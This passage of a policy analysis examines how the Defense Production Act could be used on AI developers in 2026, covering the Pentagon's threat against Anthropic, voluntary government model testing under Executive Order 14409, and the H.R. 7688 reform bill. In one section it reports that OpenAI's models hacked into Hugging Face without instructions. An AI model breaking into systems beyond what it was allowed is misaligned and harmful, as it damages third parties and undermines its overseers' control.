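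How much a few weeks would matter depends on the demand. If the Pentagon merely took priority over commercial customers, Anthropic could restore their service as soon as it won. If the Pentagon got Claude without usage terms, it could use the model for surveillance or weapons in the meantime, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing. A retraining order would give a court more time, because training the new model would take a while. Once the model existed, an injunction could stop the military from using it, but the government would have to be trusted to destroy its copies.

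Rozenshtein added that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior, not a win in court. Uncertain law can strengthen such a threat, since the company must weigh the risk of prosecution against an argument that no judge has tested. Hegseth's threat did not change Anthropic's answer, however.

### Safety measures as a condition of supply

Title I might also be used for a purpose opposite to Hegseth's. A government worried about theft could place an order for Larkspur's model that requires Larkspur to guard the weights to a stated standard. Buyers routinely specify what they want, and a military buyer would naturally ask for security.

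Larkspur could resist with the arguments Anthropic would use. If it normally runs its model in a commercial data center with ordinary protections, a hardened version is arguably a service it does not perform. If its customers accept its standard security terms, it could argue that the Pentagon is refusing to meet them. Commerce could override both objections. The government would also have a good reason to insist on protecting every copy of the weights, because the Pentagon's copy may be identical to the commercial one, and a spy who stole the commercial copy would then have the military's model.

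A requirement to pass safety tests before releasing a model to the public is harder to connect to a Pentagon order. The Pentagon can test the model it buys and reject it if it fails. The timing of Larkspur's public release does not affect whether the Pentagon's copy works.

Bullock and colleagues considered two ways to use Title I for broader oversight. One was the licensing scheme built on scarce chips. The words "upon such conditions" fit this scheme better than they fit Hegseth's case, because the conditions would bind the companies receiving the chips. However, an allocation order must have specific start and end dates, and Commerce must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. If Commerce rationed chips across the whole civilian market, the president would also have to approve a scarcity finding. A developer that already owned enough chips for its next model could ignore the scheme.

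In the other, the government would order developers that did not meet the requirements to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. This would be clumsy because a rated order displaces commercial work only as far as needed to fill it, so the government would have to buy nearly all of a developer's computing time and find a use for it. An order for 35 days of a cluster's time would only delay a training run by about 35 days.

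Commerce's rules let it issue a directive telling a company to "stop or reduce production of an item". Those words alone might cover a training run, but Commerce can use directives, like other allocation orders, only to deal with a supply problem. In wartime, it might stop a factory from making cars so that the steel could go into tanks. Stopping Larkspur's training run because the model might help someone build a weapon would not address a supply problem, because the government would not need the freed machines for anything else.

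Supporters of a broader reading could cite guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body that coordinates use of the Act, which says the Title I powers can help protect against "acts of terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics, and catastrophic disasters". Bullock and colleagues noted that researchers have linked frontier models to all four. In practice, though, agencies used priority ratings during the pandemic to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients made, and never to restrict a product. Bullock and colleagues thought aggressive uses were unlikely for this reason.

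The government can therefore use a supply power to impose a security requirement on something it is buying or rationing, for as long as the order lasts. The power is a poor basis for a standing rule on how developers must test their models or when they may release them. If "upon such conditions" were read broadly enough for one president to make Larkspur add safeguards it does not want, the next could use the same reading to make Anthropic remove safeguards it wants to keep.

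## March to December 2026: voluntary testing and a bill to narrow the Act

After its break with Anthropic, the Trump administration asked AI developers to volunteer for government testing. It does not appear to have tried to restore the compulsory reports it had ended in January 2025. The House began work on a bill to rewrite the Act.

Trump set out the testing policy in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the order asks for up to 30 days of access to new models, whereas a May draft that Trump abandoned had asked for up to 90.

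### Executive Order 14409

The order deals with "covered frontier models". A model counts if its "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold that officials set using a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to build the benchmark and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

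- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

Suppose Larkspur plans to give a covered model to a group of electric utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Government testers could have the model from 2 August, 60 days before the public release. Under BIS's proposed quarterly schedule, the government might have received Larkspur's test results a month after that release.

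The order also gives the government some influence over who gets a model first. Officials might need a scarcity finding to make that choice under Title I, but under the order they need only the developer's agreement.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the law firm Alston & Bird's description of it as disclaiming "any authority" to create such requirements is too broad. The disclaimer also doesn't cover reporting, so Commerce could send developers a compulsory survey under section 705 without contradicting the order, which never mentions the Act.

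### How the order compares with the 2023 duties

| | Biden's reporting duties | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory, under section 705 | Voluntary |
| Models | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Who can tell whether a model counts | The developer, from its own records | The NSA director |
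| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity | Nothing |
| Timing | During planning and training, with quarterly notices under BIS's proposal | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
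| Confidentiality | Section 705's rule, with criminal penalties | Terms left to the framework |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine, prison or contempt of court | None |

The order improves on the duties Biden imposed by letting officials run their own tests. But a developer that cooperates fully with the order does not have to tell the government about its next training run, the location of its computing clusters, or whether its model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

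Larkspur could work out for itself whether it had used 10^26 operations, but it cannot tell whether its model would meet the secret threshold on a classified test. If it never asks, it could release a covered model without knowing that the government wanted to see it. Officials have a reason to keep the threshold secret, since a published benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government fears most.

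The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. A compulsory version would solve only the first of these problems. The service also noted that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, and that the government's files could attract attackers. Opponents of BIS's proposal had also warned of theft in 2024.

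### How voluntary the testing is

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. This concern soon had a basis, because the administration was also restricting models by other means.

By early July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the restriction covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They said that OpenAI had also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

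Neither MeriTalk nor the Congressional Research Service names the law behind the Anthropic restriction. Export controls are the most likely legal basis, because they can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Act is an unlikely basis, because its supply powers exist to get products to the government and section 705 does not let officials cut off a company's customers.

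The restriction probably makes the voluntary review harder to refuse. A developer that has seen the government cut off a rival's foreign customers may decide it is safer to give the NSA 30 days. Baker described the same effect with the Act in 2021, writing that the availability of a power can be enough to get cooperation. But a developer can judge that risk only if it knows the rules. The White House had reportedly finished the framework on time, but in early August it had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The senators wanted Congress to put a public framework into law.

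### Proposals after the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, without instructions to do so. The breach produced several proposals for new powers:

- A bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
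- Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.
- OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, as a Reuters report in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) recounts.

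As reported, none of these proposals would use the Act, and no one in Congress or the administration appears to have proposed reviving compulsory reports under section 705. That section could not have provided most of what the proposals called for, because it does not let the government shut down a system or set a testing standard.

The Act could, however, have helped establish the facts of the breach. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" of the incident. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. BIS could have demanded much of the same material under section 705 and promised to keep it confidential, which would have weakened OpenAI's case for redacting it. BIS would have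 had to tie its questions to the Act's purposes. That seems feasible, because the Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and agents that can break into one company's systems may be able to break into a utility's.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. AP reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives the government less than an ordinary purchase contract would. Larkspur did not sign. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation against the company.

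### The Act in other industries

The administration kept using the Act outside AI. In April Trump invoked Title III to expand several kinds of energy supply, including natural gas pipelines and storage. In September the Pentagon invested $11.4 million in Stellant Systems, a California maker of satellite amplifiers, in a deal that Newsroom America lists under the Act.

The largest need was for munitions. War with Iran had strained American reserves, including those of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). On 11 June Trump wrote to Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. This wording matches the finding that section 708 requires before the government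 can consult companies about a voluntary agreement.

The memorandum therefore seems to have prepared the way for agreements that munitions makers could decline. The Pentagon could already use rated orders to put its missiles first in a factory's queue. Unlike rated orders, agreements could let competitors share scarce parts or divide up production with less fear of an antitrust suit.

On 16 November the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to learn which costs, delays and approval requirements keep the defense industry from making more use of additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. It is unclear whether answering is mandatory, though BIS has long run mandatory surveys of this kind. BIS also surveyed AI developers in 2024, and Trump could direct it to question them again.

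### What H.R. 7688 would do to Title I

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the bill rewrites most of the Act and Congress had been discussing changes since 2025. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version on 15 April by 41 votes to 0.

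The Congressional Research Service says the bill would let a president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. That would be a large change, because most of the Pentagon's rated orders are routine purchases unrelated to any declared emergency.

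The text of Bill Sponsor's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is narrower. It adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), which already restricts the president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. To use that power, he would have to make the two existing findings, including the one on scarcity, and also be addressing one of the three kinds of emergency. These conditions would not apply to an order for the government's own use.

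The narrower reading is probably right. The bill keeps a requirement that agencies write priority and allocation rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions", which would make little sense if the powers existed only in emergencies. It is also hard to believe that 41 members of both parties unanimously meant to end routine priority ratings. Still, anyone relying on the bill to restrain the Pentagon would want Congress to clarify this before passing it.

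### The February threat under the bill

On the narrower reading, the new condition would not have stopped Hegseth from sending Anthropic an order, because he wanted Claude for military use, not control over its distribution to the public.

A smaller edit in the bill, deleting "or appropriate" from section 101(a), would have mattered more. The section now covers orders that the president deems "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. Without "or appropriate", the government would have had to claim that it needed Anthropic's work. A defense official had said that it did, but three days after the meeting Trump wrote that the government did not need it, and Anthropic's lawyers would have quoted him. The president would still decide what was necessary, though, and courts would probably defer to him unless he had contradicted himself this plainly.

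If the Congressional Research Service's reading is right, Hegseth would also have needed a declared emergency. Presidents renew many of these every year, including one over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015. But Hegseth would have struggled to show that his order addressed that emergency. He was demanding Claude for all lawful uses, and it is hard to see how dropping a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would address foreign cyberattacks. Trump could have declared a new emergency to fit the order, since the law on national emergencies does not define an emergency. The requirement would have made the threat slower to carry out and more conspicuous, but would not have ruled it out.

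The bill leaves the main legal questions about the threat open. It keeps the president's power to choose any person he finds capable, and it keeps the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation clause. A court would still have to decide whether Claude without its usage limits is the same product, and whether the government can order a company to retrain a model.

One provision could leave a developer worse off by letting agency heads "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Anthropic's best defenses to a rated order came from Commerce's regulations. If AI models count as critical technologies, the Commerce Secretary might be able to waive those regulations for a single purchase without taking public comments. Commerce can already override a refusal, so a waiver would matter more for the limits it has placed on its own allocation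 orders. The Congressional Research Service noted that the bill does not define which regulations are "relevant".

The bill clearly restricts the licensing scheme based on scarce chips that Bullock and colleagues described. On either reading, rationing chips across the civilian market would need a declared emergency and could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days that the president would have to justify to Congress.

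### Information powers under the bill

H.R. 7688 would strengthen section 705 more than it would limit it. The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for willfully refusing a demand and for officials who leak a company's answers. Even the higher fine would be small for a large developer, so contempt of court would remain the greater threat.

The bill would also bar the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which covers anything whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. If someone used Larkspur's model to plan an attack and BIS asked for a report, Larkspur could describe what happened and how its safeguards failed, but BIS could not demand the user's private conversations if they contained such information. The ban would also prevent one form of the surveillance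 that Amodei feared, in which officials use section 705 to collect sensitive information that people share with chatbots.

The bill would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense, which would help the government defend a demand for test results. BIS's request for results on biological weapons had been hard to tie to the Act's purposes. Under the new definition, officials could say that they needed to know whether a model makes an epidemic more likely. The bill would expand the definition again. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries.

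The bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the interagency committee that coordinates the Act's use. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to study, and the bill would require it to consider AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors and other fields. It would analyze how those technologies affect work essential to national defense and how agencies and industry could use them. The subcommittee could advise the government on AI, but the provision gives it no power over developers.

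Finally, the bill would renew the Act until 30 September 2031, which would give a future administration time to write a reporting rule and enforce it for several years. BIS could not count on that much time under the short extensions that followed the 2025 lapse.

### The Act's status in December 2026

In early December 2026 the Act is still in force, but its main powers expire on 11 December. They had been due to expire on 30 September, but the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September extended them. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for transportation and veterans' programs but not the Act. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's text changes the date in the Act's sunset clause, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the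 extended programs. The measure passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Because Congress acted four weeks early, the powers did not lapse as they had the previous autumn.

Congress used the annual defense bill to extend the Act in December 2025, and it could do so again. The House passed this year's version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a Senate motion to open debate on its own version failed in a 50 to 46 vote, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Negotiators are now working informally from the House bill and the Senate committee's version. AI is among the subjects they have to settle, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The House bill would also renew for ten years a law on sharing cyber-threat information that, like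 the Act, expires on 11 December. It is not clear whether either version renews the Defense Production Act or limits its use on AI developers.

The defense bill may not pass in time. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its prospects uncertain because the parties disagree about total spending and possible new military action against Iran. Congress could instead attach a short extension of the Act to another stopgap lasting into January or March, or let the powers lapse.

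The approaching expiry date already weakens any threat to use the Act. If the Pentagon had sent Larkspur an ordinary rated order on 1 December, Larkspur would have 15 working days to accept or reject it, until 22 December. The powers end 11 days before that. The sunset clause preserves contracts made before the expiry date, but Larkspur would not yet have made one.

H.R. 7688 will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it or move its provisions into another bill. By mid-August no one had introduced a Senate companion. In the next Congress, Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, an early critic of Hegseth's threat, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the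 Act, and would normally become its chair.
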